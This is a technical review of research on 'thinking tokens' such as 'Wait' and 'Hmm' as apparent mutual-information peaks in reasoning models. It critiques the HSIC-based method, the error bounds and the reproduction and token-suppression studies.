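# Thinking tokens such as "Wait" and "Hmm" as mutual-information peaks in language-model reasoning

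## How information about the answer is measured at each token

*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model's internal state is only weakly related to the correct answer at most words of its written reasoning, but that the relation jumps at a few scattered words. The paper called these jumps mutual-information peaks. The tokens at the peaks were often words like "So", "Hmm" and "Wait", which the paper named thinking tokens.

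A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model has a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, at every token position. The last layer's hidden state matters most here because the model computes the next token's probabilities directly from it.

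A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The model without this extra training is the base model. Qian and colleagues studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, and five models that DeepSeek made by giving reasoning training to existing Llama and Qwen models.

Mutual information (MI) is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits and defined as I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a question has four equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 2 bits, and a clue that rules out two of them carries 1 bit. Both variables have to vary for the measure to be meaningful. If the answer is fixed, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information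 is zero whatever the clue.

### From a reasoning trace to a row of scores

Qian and colleagues drew 100 random problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems with written solutions. Their procedure for each problem was this:

1. The model receives the question and generates its own solution, one token at a time.
2. For each generated token, the researchers keep the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicted it. They write h_t for the state at the t-th token.
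3. They feed the reference solution into the same model as a separate text and keep a hidden state from that as well, h_y.
4. They compute a score for how strongly h_t depends on h_y, at every t. A trace of 500 tokens gives 500 scores.

The reference solution, which Qian and colleagues call the "golden answer", contains the intermediate reasoning steps as well as the final solution. They specify this in the NeurIPS version of the paper, but the June 2025 version was vague about it. A high score might therefore reflect the answer itself, a step on the way to it, or just the way people write out mathematics, since worked solutions also contain many instances of "So" and "Let". The authors do not report scores against the final answer alone, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

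They also do not specify which token of the reference solution h_y comes from. It is presumably the last, since only the last token's state can depend on the whole text.

In step 2, the state h_t depends only on the question and the tokens before t. The score at a "Wait" is therefore computed from the state that the model uses to predict "Wait", before it has processed the word, so a peak there cannot be an effect of the word. If the state holds information about the answer, the model had already computed it by the end of the previous token. The method for labelling peaks fits this reading, since the authors pass the high-scoring state through the model's output layer and take the most probable token.

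### The HSIC score

Nobody can compute the mutual information between two such vectors directly, because that would require the joint probability density of variables with thousands of dimensions. In *The HSIC Bottleneck*, Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (2019) point out a more basic obstacle, which is that the true mutual information is infinite when a continuous input passes through a network with no randomness. They replaced it with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005. Qian and colleagues do the same.

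HSIC starts from n paired samples, (x_1, y_1) up to (x_n, y_n). It asks whether samples that are similar in x also tend to be similar in y. The similarity of two values comes from a Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This similarity equals 1 when the values coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger bandwidth σ makes it fall more slowly. With σ = 50, two values 50 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two values 150 apart have a similarity of 0.01. With σ = 400, two values 150 apart have a similarity of 0.93. Qian and colleagues picked σ by a grid search between 50 and 400, but do not state what the search optimised. Ma and colleagues warn that on finite data the choice of σ emphasises relationships at some scales over others.

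All the similarities among the x values go into an n × n matrix K_X, and those among the y values into K_Y. The score is

HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is a matrix that subtracts row and column averages, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In effect the formula multiplies each centred similarity in x by the matching one in y and adds up the products.

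Suppose there are four samples. Samples 1 and 2 have nearly the same x, as do samples 3 and 4, and the two pairs are far apart. If the y values group the same way, the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. If the y values instead group sample 1 with 3 and sample 2 with 4, the score is 0, because a sample's x group doesn't help predict its y group.

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, which is also when mutual information is zero. The two measures have little correspondence beyond this. Ma and colleagues say that HSIC has no interpretation in bits, and that its exact relation to mutual information "has not been established". The reported "MI peaks" are peaks in an HSIC score.

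### What counts as a peak

To pick out the peaks, Qian and colleagues use a standard outlier rule from the statistician John Tukey. Take all the scores in one trace. Let Q1 be the value that a quarter of them fall below, Q3 the value that a quarter of them exceed, and IQR (the interquartile range) the distance between the two. A token is an MI peak if its score is above

Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

If Q1 is 0.10 and Q3 is 0.14, the threshold is 0.14 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.20, so a token that scores 0.21 is a peak. In a more variable trace, where Q1 is 0.10 and Q3 is 0.30, the threshold would be 0.60 and the same score would be well below it.

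The threshold is therefore relative to each trace, and some peaks will appear without any special mechanism. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.35% of positions would lie above the threshold, or one or two in a trace of 500 tokens. A distribution with a longer upper tail would produce more. The rule also ignores the order of the scores, so ten high scores in a row would count as ten peaks, even though the authors describe peaks as sudden increases.

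### What the samples are

HSIC requires many pairs of vectors, but each position in a trace supplies only one pair, h_t and h_y. With n = 1 the formula is undefined, because H and the denominator are both zero. Qian and colleagues do not say what they use as the n samples.

Related papers describe their samples more clearly. Ma and colleagues use the examples in a training batch, which they assume are independent draws from one distribution. *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024), an earlier paper by Chen Qian and a partly different team, compares a layer's activations over a whole dataset with its labels, so each example provides one pair of activation and label. In *Think or Not?* (2025), Xixian Yong and colleagues generate 10 responses to each question, have another model paraphrase the correct solution 10 times, and estimate HSIC from the responses and paraphrases.

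None of these readings fits the thinking-token experiment. The paper plots separate trajectories for individual problems, so the samples cannot be different problems. It also sets the temperature to 0, so the model always takes its most probable token and repeated runs would give the same trace.

The samples are most likely the coordinates of the vectors, so the first number in h_t pairs with the first number in h_y, the second with the second, and so on. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) provides some outside support for this reading, since it describes following the authors' implementation on 512 dimensions taken from the last-layer state.

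If that is right, the score measures a kind of resemblance between two particular vectors: whether coordinates with similar values in one also have similar values in the other. Despite its name, it does not estimate how much uncertainty about the answer the state removes, because nothing about the answer varies within a single problem. The coordinates of a hidden state are also not independent draws from a common distribution. And two vectors from the same model can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the answer. For instance, if a few coordinates are large at almost every token, any two texts will get a sizeable score. Scoring each trace against the reference solution to a different problem would test for this. If the peaks stayed in the same places, they would have little to do with the answer. Qian and colleagues do not report that control.

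### Scores that the stated formula cannot produce

The published numbers raise a separate problem. Similarities under a Gaussian kernel lie between 0 and 1, so the HSIC score for n samples cannot exceed n² / (4(n − 1)²). This limit is 1 for two samples, 0.44 for four (the matched example above reaches it) and about 0.25 for 512, so the score cannot exceed 1 for any number of samples.

Yet the average scores that Qian and colleagues report for Qwen-based models, from 1.31 to 4.04, exceed the ceiling. Their averages for Llama-based models, from 0.04 to 0.13, are below it. The problem also affects the later scores of Yauw and colleagues, many of which are above 0.9.

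A normalised version of HSIC might be the explanation. Ma and colleagues give the plain formula, but in their experiments they use

nHSIC = tr(K̃_X K̃_Y), with K̃ = K̄ (K̄ + εnI)⁻¹

where K̄ is a centred similarity matrix and ε a small constant. The normalisation shrinks each eigenvalue of the matrix to something below 1, but the trace adds them up and nothing then divides by the number of samples. Two vectors that share several independent patterns of variation can therefore score 3 or 4. This would account for the Qwen figures. It remains a guess, though, and if it is correct then the formula in the paper is not the one behind the results.

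The difference between the two versions may not matter much for the peaks, since the outlier rule compares tokens within one trace and a constant change of scale would leave the peaks where they are. But the two versions differ by more than scale and could rank tokens differently. Comparisons of absolute scores between model families are even less reliable. The paper's text doesn't settle either question, so checking them would require looking at the released code.

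### Two theorems about error

Qian and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to care about the peaks. They prove two bounds on the probability p_e that a model's answer ŷ differs from the correct answer y. Both depend on how much information about y the whole sequence of hidden states h_1, …, h_T contains. The authors write that total as a sum,

Σ I(y; h_j | h_1, …, h_{j−1})

in which each term counts only what the j-th state adds to the states before it. Subtracting the sum from H(y) leaves H(y | h), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once all the states are known. With |Y| for the number of possible answers and H_b(p_e) for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p_e, the theorems are:

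- Theorem 1: p_e ≥ [H(y | h) − H_b(p_e)] / log(|Y| − 1)
- Theorem 2: p_e ≤ ½ H(y | h)

Theorem 1 is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose you know the model's answer and want the correct one. You first need to learn whether the model was right, which takes at most H_b(p_e) bits on average. If it was wrong, which happens with probability p_e, you must find the correct answer among the other |Y| − 1, which takes at most log(|Y| − 1) bits. So the uncertainty that remains after seeing the model's answer is at most H_b(p_e) + p_e log(|Y| − 1). The model computes its answer from its hidden states, so the answer cannot contain more information about y than the states do. H(y | h) therefore has the same upper bound, and rearranging gives the theorem.

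The proof of Theorem 2 considers a reader who sees all the hidden states and names the most probable answer. With two possible answers, the reader's chance of error is the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most half the entropy in bits. The error and half the entropy are both 0 at certainty and both ½ at 50–50. Between those points the error rises in a straight line, and half the entropy follows a curve above it. The proof extends this bound to any number of answers by merging two of them at a time, then averages over the possible sequences of states.

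With four equally likely answers, and so 2 bits of uncertainty at the start, the bounds come out as follows.

| Information in the states | Lowest possible error | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.75 | 1 (no constraint) |
| 1 bit | about 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 bits | about 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

Both bounds fall as information rises, as the authors want, but the ranges of error they allow at different information levels overlap. A model with 1.5 bits could be wrong 25% of the time while a model with 1 bit is wrong only 19% of the time. The abstract's claim that error decreases as mutual information increases is therefore stronger than the theorems establish.

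### Why the theorems do not reach the data

The theorems are stated in bits, but the experiment produces HSIC scores, which do not convert into bits. Even a perfect estimate of mutual information at each token would be the wrong quantity, because the theorems depend on the new information each state adds, and the experiment scores each state separately. Suppose the state at token 40 narrows the answer from four equally likely options to two, and the state at token 90 narrows it to the same two. Each state scored separately has 1 bit of information about the answer, but the two together also have only 1 bit, so the second state does not change the bounds. Such repetition is expected in a reasoning trace because each state depends on all the text before it.

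The proof of Theorem 2 also assumes that the predictor always picks the most probable answer given the hidden states, which a language model need not do. Suppose a model's hidden states fully determine the correct answer, but the model always outputs a wrong one. Then H(y | h) is 0 and the error rate is 1. The theorem holds for the best possible predictor from the hidden states, but the authors state it for the model's own error probability, for which it is false.

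The state from which the model predicts its first token already depends on the whole question. If different questions lead to different states, and each question has one correct answer, an ideal reader could identify the question from that state, solve it, and know y before the trace begins. Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard this would be, so the first state would contain all of H(y), every later term in the sum would be zero, and a peak halfway through could add nothing. Qian and colleagues suggest the opposite, that MI peaks "can effectively increase this cumulative MI". To show this rigorously, they would need a measure of what the model itself can extract from a state, which neither mutual information nor HSIC provides.

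The NeurIPS version does address a different worry, about length. A longer trace adds terms to the sum in the theorems, but this does not mean that a longer trace always helps. The paper explains that the comparison is meant to apply at a fixed trace length, and that the sum can never exceed the uncertainty about the answer, whatever the length. It adds that long traces can also do harm as noise accumulates from step to step, and proposes an extra term in Theorem 1 that depends on the trace length and the noise. The paper does not derive this function or fit it to data. The function could grow in proportion to length, or faster, or in some more complicated way.

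## Where the peaks occur and whether they can be reproduced

Qian and colleagues counted peaks in the traces that the six reasoning models wrote for the 100 MATH problems. Below are the averages per trace, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shortened to Qwen-7B and the other DeepSeek models' names shortened in the same way:

| Model | Tokens | Peaks | Share of positions | Average gap between peaks | Longest gap |
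|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 508 | 2.6 | 0.51% | 87 | 153 |
| QwQ-32B | 490 | 5.4 | 1.10% | 67 | 168 |
| Qwen-32B | 511 | 10.8 | 2.12% | 59 | 138 |
| Llama-70B | 512 | 16.6 | 3.24% | 35 | 93 |
| Qwen-14B | 510 | 18.3 | 3.59% | 31 | 86 |
| Llama-8B | 511 | 24.5 | 4.80% | 28 | 69 |

The benchmark for normally distributed scores is 0.35% of tokens, or 1.8 peaks in a 508-token trace. Qwen-7B has 2.6, less than one peak more. Llama-8B departs from the benchmark much more clearly, with about 14 times as many peaks. The number of peaks doesn't follow model size.

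The uneven gaps that Qian and colleagues also point to provide little evidence for their suggestion that peaks "may emerge opportunistically at key moments", because random placement produces uneven gaps too. If 24 or 25 peaks fell at random in 511 tokens, the longest gap would average about 75 tokens, and the reported figure for Llama-8B is 69. The same calculation gives 98 for Llama-70B and 166 for QwQ-32B, against reported values of 93 and 168. The shortest gaps are a partial exception, since they average at least 5 tokens in every model, which is more than random placement would give for the models with many peaks. This is consistent with peaks falling on words that open sentences, although traces with few peaks also raise the average.

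### Only the opening of each trace

The trace lengths are suspiciously similar. Llama-70B's traces average 512.00 tokens over 100 problems, which is plausible only if generation stopped at 512 tokens whether or not the model had finished.

Reasoning models often write far more than 512 tokens on hard problems. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined a public set of 800 traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. "Wait" alone appeared 77 times per trace on average, and a trace with that many must be well over 512 tokens long.

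The peak counts therefore cover only the opening of long traces, where a model typically restates the problem and makes a first attempt. The final answer and much of the rechecking come later, and it is unknown whether peaks become more or less common there.

### Reasoning models against base models

If reasoning training produces the peaks, base models should have weaker ones. Qian and colleagues tested this by running the same problem-solving procedure on the model each DeepSeek model was trained from. They left out QwQ-32B because its developers have not disclosed which model they started from.

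They measured peak height as a peak's distance above the median score, divided by the interquartile range, and averaged this over all peaks. The average can't be close to zero, because the outlier rule only counts scores well above the rest as peaks. Even the few peaks in a normal distribution would have an average height of about 2.2. Each cell below lists the base model first and the reasoning model second.

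| Pair | Mean score | Standard deviation | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.086 → 0.128 | 0.051 → 0.071 | 3.36 → 4.52 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 2.63 → 2.75 |
| Qwen-14B | 1.31 → 3.35 | 0.43 → 0.67 | 2.65 → 3.08 |
| Qwen-32B | 1.77 → 4.04 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 2.55 → 2.60 |
| Llama-70B | 0.040 → 0.060 | 0.028 → 0.048 | 2.43 → 3.29 |

All fifteen comparisons favour the reasoning model, but they are not equally informative. The standard deviation rises partly because the scores themselves rise. In four of the five pairs it grows by a smaller factor than the mean, so the scores vary less relative to their average after reasoning training. Peak height is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The gain in peak height is clear in both Llama pairs and small in Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B. A difference of 0.05 over 100 problems could easily be noise,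 and the table has no error margins.

The base version of Llama-8B also has taller peaks (3.36) than four of the five reasoning models. So tall peaks do not require reasoning training, even if the training tends to raise them.

Each model also wrote its own solution, so the models in a pair differ in wording as well as training. A base model that writes in a textbook style will use fewer words like "Hmm", and its scores would differ for that reason alone. Scoring both models on the same text would separate the two effects. In addition, the "base" model for Qwen-7B was already specialised in mathematics, and the one for Llama-70B was already trained to follow instructions.

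For the NeurIPS version, Qian and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Peak height again favoured the reasoning models, by smaller margins than on MATH:

| Pair | MATH | GPQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 3.36 → 4.52 | 3.52 → 4.08 | 3.63 → 3.84 |
| Qwen-14B | 2.65 → 3.08 | 2.77 → 2.94 | 2.44 → 2.63 |

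This makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to mathematics, at least for these two models.

### Which words appear at the peaks

The abstract gives "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" as examples of words at peaks. In the appendix, Qian and colleagues list the most frequent ones by model:

- Llama-8B, Qwen-14B, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B: "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay"
- Qwen-7B: "So", "The", "Let", "To", "and" and "Since"
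- QwQ-32B: "To", "the", "we" and "Let"

"Wait" is in none of these lists, but it is in a longer one that was compiled for a later experiment after removing punctuation, single characters and other tokens with little meaning. The fifteen words in that list are: "So", "Let", "Hmm", "I", "Okay", "First", "Wait", "But", "Now", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If", "Maybe" and "To". Only "Hmm", "Wait" and "Maybe" clearly express doubt, so reflection words are a minority of the thinking tokens. Most of the others are connectives that begin a sentence or a step. The 512-token limit may partly explain why reflection words are a minority, since "Okay", "First" and "Let" are natural ways to begin a solution.

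On GPQA the peak words largely matched those from MATH. On MedQA "Let", "So" and "But" remained common, but "Admin", "Perform", "She" and "He" also appeared. "Admin" is presumably the first part of "Administer". Medical exam answers often begin with words like "Administer" and "Perform", so these peaks may occur because the trace and the reference solution share vocabulary.

All these lists are counts of the words found at peaks, which isn't enough to show that peaks are more likely at some words than at others. A word may appear often at peaks only because it is common in the text, as "The" is in English and "So" is in worked mathematics. It would be more useful to compare the share of all "So" tokens that are peaks with the same share for other words, but Qian and colleagues do not report these figures.

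Kim and colleagues ran a very small test of whether the word itself matters. They used the official code on one problem from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the base Qwen3-8B model and a version trained further on traces full of expressed doubt. Both started on a wrong path. The trained version kept a high score while writing phrases such as "Wait, let me check", and eventually reached the right answer. The base version's score fell almost to zero and it never recovered.

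Kim and colleagues found that the score tended to rise at thinking tokens, but it did not rise at a "Hmm" that led to no evaluation of the work. They conclude that expressing uncertainty matters, rather than the particular word used to express it. A single problem is too little evidence to establish this, and the contrast between the models could have another cause. The base model had fallen into a loop and was still repeating the same identity at "Step 245", so its low score could reflect the repetition rather than a lack of doubt.

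### A re-run on three models

Yauw and colleagues applied the method more widely, to Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B, with 200 problems in each of four domains: school mathematics, short Python programs, true-or-false logic expressions and common-sense questions. The percentages below are the share of problems with at least one peak.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
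| Qwen-7B | 63% | 79.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-14B | 35% | 54% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama-8B | 96.5% | 87% | 91.5% | 89.5% |

The share of problems whose traces have peaks ranges from none to all, even among logic problems scored at the same bandwidth, σ = 50. Yauw and colleagues attribute Qwen-7B's failure partly to the size of its hidden states, which they think makes the similarities uninformative when the reference is ordinary prose. Whatever the cause, whether a trace has peaks depends heavily on how the method interacts with the model and the kind of reference.

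The mathematics column is the closest to the original experiment, but its result for Qwen-14B is hard to reconcile with that experiment. Qian and colleagues reported an average of 18 peaks per trace, whereas the re-run found none in 65% of problems. Many traces could have no peaks even with that average, but the set-ups also differed. Yauw and colleagues used easier problems and let Qwen-14B and Llama-8B write up to 4,096 tokens. For mathematics, their reference was the final number without the worked solution, and they averaged the hidden states over its tokens. Kim and colleagues used the hidden state at the answer's last token.

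Measuring against the number alone matters because a peak against the full solution might only reflect mathematical prose. On this measure, Qwen-7B's three most common peak tokens in mathematics were a line break, a double space and the digit 0. The other two models fit the original description better. Qwen-14B's peaks fell on words like "So", "Let" and "Okay", and Llama-8B's on "Total", "First", "Next" and "Finally".

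### How the bandwidth changes the result

Yauw and colleagues then varied the bandwidth on the saved Qwen-7B traces. This again gives the share of problems with any peak:

| Domain | σ = 10 | σ = 25 | σ = 50 | σ = 100 | σ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52% | 52% | 62.5% | 82.5% | 94% |
| Code | 89.5% | 91% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Logic | 41.5% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 60.5% |
| Common sense | 46.5% | 9.5% | 4% | 22% | 88% |

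The paper describes the σ = 50 column as an exact reproduction of its main results, but the column lists 94% for code, while the main results list 79.5%. The broad pattern is large enough that this discrepancy hardly affects it.

The peaks also fell on different tokens as the bandwidth changed. At narrow bandwidths they were mostly on punctuation and spaces, and at σ = 100 and above they moved to words like "So", "Let" and "The". The traces were identical, so which words look important depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Qian and colleagues searched σ values between 50 and 400, a range that covers the settings where connectives appear.

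In Yauw and colleagues' breakdown by domain, the three most common peak tokens for mathematics remained punctuation, spaces or digits at every bandwidth, which contradicts their claim that the shift also happened in mathematics. The shift is clear in logic and common sense and partial in code. So for Qwen-7B on mathematics, the re-run did not reproduce the finding that peaks fall mainly on thinking tokens.

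### Do the same peaks come back?

The original experiment used one trace per problem. Yauw and colleagues also used random sampling to generate three traces with varied wording for each mathematics problem, and compared which tokens peaked. They divided the number of tokens that peaked in all three traces by the number that peaked in at least one, so 1 means the three sets were identical and 0 means no token peaked in all three.

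Excluding problems without peaks, the average overlap was 0.23 for Qwen-7B, 0.28 for Qwen-14B and 0.09 for Llama-8B. An overlap of 0.09 means that about one token in eleven recurs in every run. Some of this instability is unavoidable, since different traces contain different words. A fair benchmark would be the overlap between randomly chosen words from the same traces, which the paper does not report. It concludes that single-run results should not be used to identify particular tokens as important.

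The first token of a trace recurs most reliably. Qwen-14B began all 200 traces with "Okay", Llama-8B began all 200 with a line break, and Qwen-7B began 192 with "First". This opening token was a peak in 27% to 58% of problems, depending on the model. The model has not yet written any reasoning at that point, so the peak cannot reflect progress towards the answer. It may come from the question, or from the formatting that separates the question from the response.

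### Peaks and late-settling predictions

Yauw and colleagues also asked whether peak tokens take more computation. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. They called a token deep if this prediction came close to the final one only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens were deep, depending on the model and domain. They call this "decisive evidence" that peaks are a subset of the deep tokens.

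But 46% to 76% of all tokens were deep, so randomly chosen tokens would also overlap heavily with them. The lowest overlap, 63% for Llama-8B on code, is within that range and may be no better than chance, while the highest, 94% for Qwen-14B on logic, is well above it. Peaks probably tend to fall where the prediction settles late, but less strongly than the raw percentages suggest.

### Do peaks go with correct answers?

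The most ambitious claim in the re-run is that peaks distinguish real reasoning from lucky guesses. Yauw and colleagues sorted the mathematics problems into three groups. "Genuine" problems were solved in all three sampled runs, with at least one peak token common to all three. "Lucky" problems were supposed to be solved at least once but have no common peak token, and "silent" problems never to be solved. They report that genuine problems have fewer and sparser peaks than lucky ones, and infer that real solutions need only a few reasoning anchors.

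The counts do not match those definitions. Qwen-14B had 68 genuine and 120 lucky problems, and their sum, 188, is the number it solved in all three runs. The same holds for the other two models (58 + 101 = 159 for Qwen-7B and 68 + 48 = 116 for Llama-8B). So each model solved all of its "lucky" problems in every run, and the comparison does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

The direction is also backwards. Of Qwen-14B's 120 lucky problems, 99 had no peak in any run, whereas a genuine problem must have at least one in every run, so genuine problems have more peaks. The mistake seems to come from misreading the sign of the effect size, which runs from −1 to 1 and was −0.93 for Qwen-14B's peak counts. An appendix comparison of genuine problems with the lucky ones that had no peaks at all gives exactly −1, so a negative value must mean more peaks in the genuine group.

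Read correctly, the result is nearly automatic, because the definition of "genuine" requires peaks. The effect is still −0.58 to −0.66 when the lucky problems are limited to those with some peaks, but a problem with more peaks has more chances for one of them to recur. The opening word may also account for much of the grouping. For Qwen-14B, which had only 68 genuine problems, "Okay" recurred as a peak in all three runs 55 times.

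In a more direct test, Yauw and colleagues took the problems with peaks and compared the overlap across runs for those solved all three times with the overlap for the rest. They found no significant difference in any model (p = 0.31, 0.20 and 0.07). The Qwen-14B result is weak evidence, because only five problems with peaks were not solved every time.

Their counts allow a simpler comparison that they do not make, between problems with a peak in at least one run and problems with none:

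| Model | Solved in all three runs, with peaks | Solved in all three runs, without peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 101 of 128 (79%) | 58 of 72 (81%) |
| Qwen-14B | 89 of 94 (95%) | 99 of 106 (93%) |

Llama-8B had only four problems without peaks, too few to compare. The two Qwen models were right about equally often on problems with and without peaks. If peaks marked steps the models needed to reach the answer, the models should have been less accurate on problems without them. But these were easy problems scored against just a number, so peaks could still matter on harder problems or when scored against a full solution.

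## What happens when the words are suppressed

If thinking tokens help a model reason, a model that cannot write them should solve fewer problems. Qian and colleagues tested this by setting the probability of some thinking tokens to zero throughout generation. They banned increasing numbers of these tokens and measured accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. As a control, they banned the same number of randomly chosen non-thinking tokens.

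The paper reports that banning thinking tokens significantly reduced accuracy, while banning random tokens had almost no effect. It shows the accuracies only in a graph, without giving the size of the drop in the text.

The decline was uneven, and accuracy sometimes rose as the ban grew. Qian and colleagues explain that a model denied "Wait" may write "But wait" instead. It can do this because "Wait" and "wait" are different tokens. The researchers take the fluctuations as further evidence that thinking tokens matter. But if a model does just as well after "But wait", it needs only some way to begin a second look, rather than that particular token.

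The fluctuations could also be chance. At temperature 0, the model produces one trace per problem, and changing one early word can change everything after it. One of the benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points to accuracy.

The random-token control is also weaker than it looks. These models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, including fragments of computer code and words in many languages. Most would never appear in an English solution to a mathematics problem, so banning them changes nothing. Thinking tokens such as "So" and "Let", however, open many sentences. Qian and colleagues do not say how they drew the random tokens. If they drew them from the whole vocabulary, the control shows only that banning tokens the model would not have used does no harm. A fairer control would ban words that are as common in the traces as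 the thinking tokens, such as "The" or "we".

### Bans that did little harm

Other researchers banned similar words to save tokens, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced a method called NOWAIT. They collected words that QwQ-32B often used in its traces and settled on a list of 17:

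- "wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe"
- "but", "however", "alternatively", "alternative", "another", "other"
- "check", "double-check", "verify", "again", "now", "any"

They then banned every token containing one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". This also prevented the model from writing "But wait".

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the ban, averaged over repeated runs. AMC 2023 is the easiest of the three competitions and AIME 2025 the hardest. The second column uses the paper's labels. A distilled model learns by imitating traces that a stronger model wrote, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a model when its own attempts produce correct answers. As before, Qwen-7B refers to the DeepSeek model.

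| Model | Training | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | RL | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | RL | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 |
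| Qwen3-4B | Distilled | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Distilled | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 |
| Qwen-7B | Distilled | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 |

The claim that models do not need these words comes from the first three rows, where traces became 13% to 31% shorter and accuracy changed little or improved. One exception in those rows is Qwen3-32B, which fell from 69.2% to 63.1% on the hardest GPQA science questions. The distilled models lost 5 to 9 points on AIME 2024 and 9 to 17 on AIME 2025. Qian and colleagues also studied one of these distilled models, Qwen-7B, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

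Models also worked around this stricter ban. In one example, a vision model answering a question about a pendulum inserted the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word for "other" into English sentences. In another, Qwen3-32B still checked its solution against both original equations, but without the five near-identical derivations in its unrestricted trace.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight expressions: "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however". They tested only Qwen-1.5B, DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. Its accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, fell from 79.2% to 77.7%, and its average response shrank from 3,760 tokens to 2,547. Across six benchmarks, they report that average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.0%, but the six scores they list average 41.5% before the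 ban and 40.9% after it, a small drop.

Ding and colleagues cut every response off at 8,192 tokens. Without the ban on these words, responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 7,410 tokens, so many must have reached the limit. The share of failures that they attribute to excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37% under the ban. Since total accuracy barely changed, other kinds of failure must have become much more common. Some of these were probably problems where the model used to run out of tokens and now finished with a wrong answer. Others could be new mistakes caused by the ban, but the accuracy figures don't show how many there were of each.

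Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) suppress words more selectively in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. A self-affirming reflection is a passage in which the model rechecks a step and merely confirms it. In traces from Qwen-1.5B, they found that the model was less certain about the opening word of these passages than about that of other reflections. They therefore banned "Wait" and "wait" only where the model gave the word a probability below a threshold.

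With a threshold of 0.3, average accuracy over four benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +1.5 points across five models, but traces became only 1% to 7% shorter. At 0.9 the method is close to a full ban on the word:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | 31.7 → 28.3 | 64.9 → 64.2 | 19% |
| Qwen-7B | Distilled | 50.8 → 47.1 | 81.3 → 80.2 | 17% |
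| Qwen-32B | Distilled | 70.4 → 66.3 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | RL | 78.3 → 76.7 | 92.2 → 91.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 80.4 → 78.8 | 92.5 → 91.9 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise savings of 8% to 19%, but they used different thresholds for different models and apparently chose them after seeing the results on the same benchmarks. That makes the trade-off look slightly better than a user should expect.

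### Which differences could explain the conflict

The strength of the ban cannot explain why the results differ. Ding and colleagues call their method a penalty, but they made it strong enough to block the words entirely. Qian and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also blocked the words entirely, and only Liu and colleagues used a partial ban.

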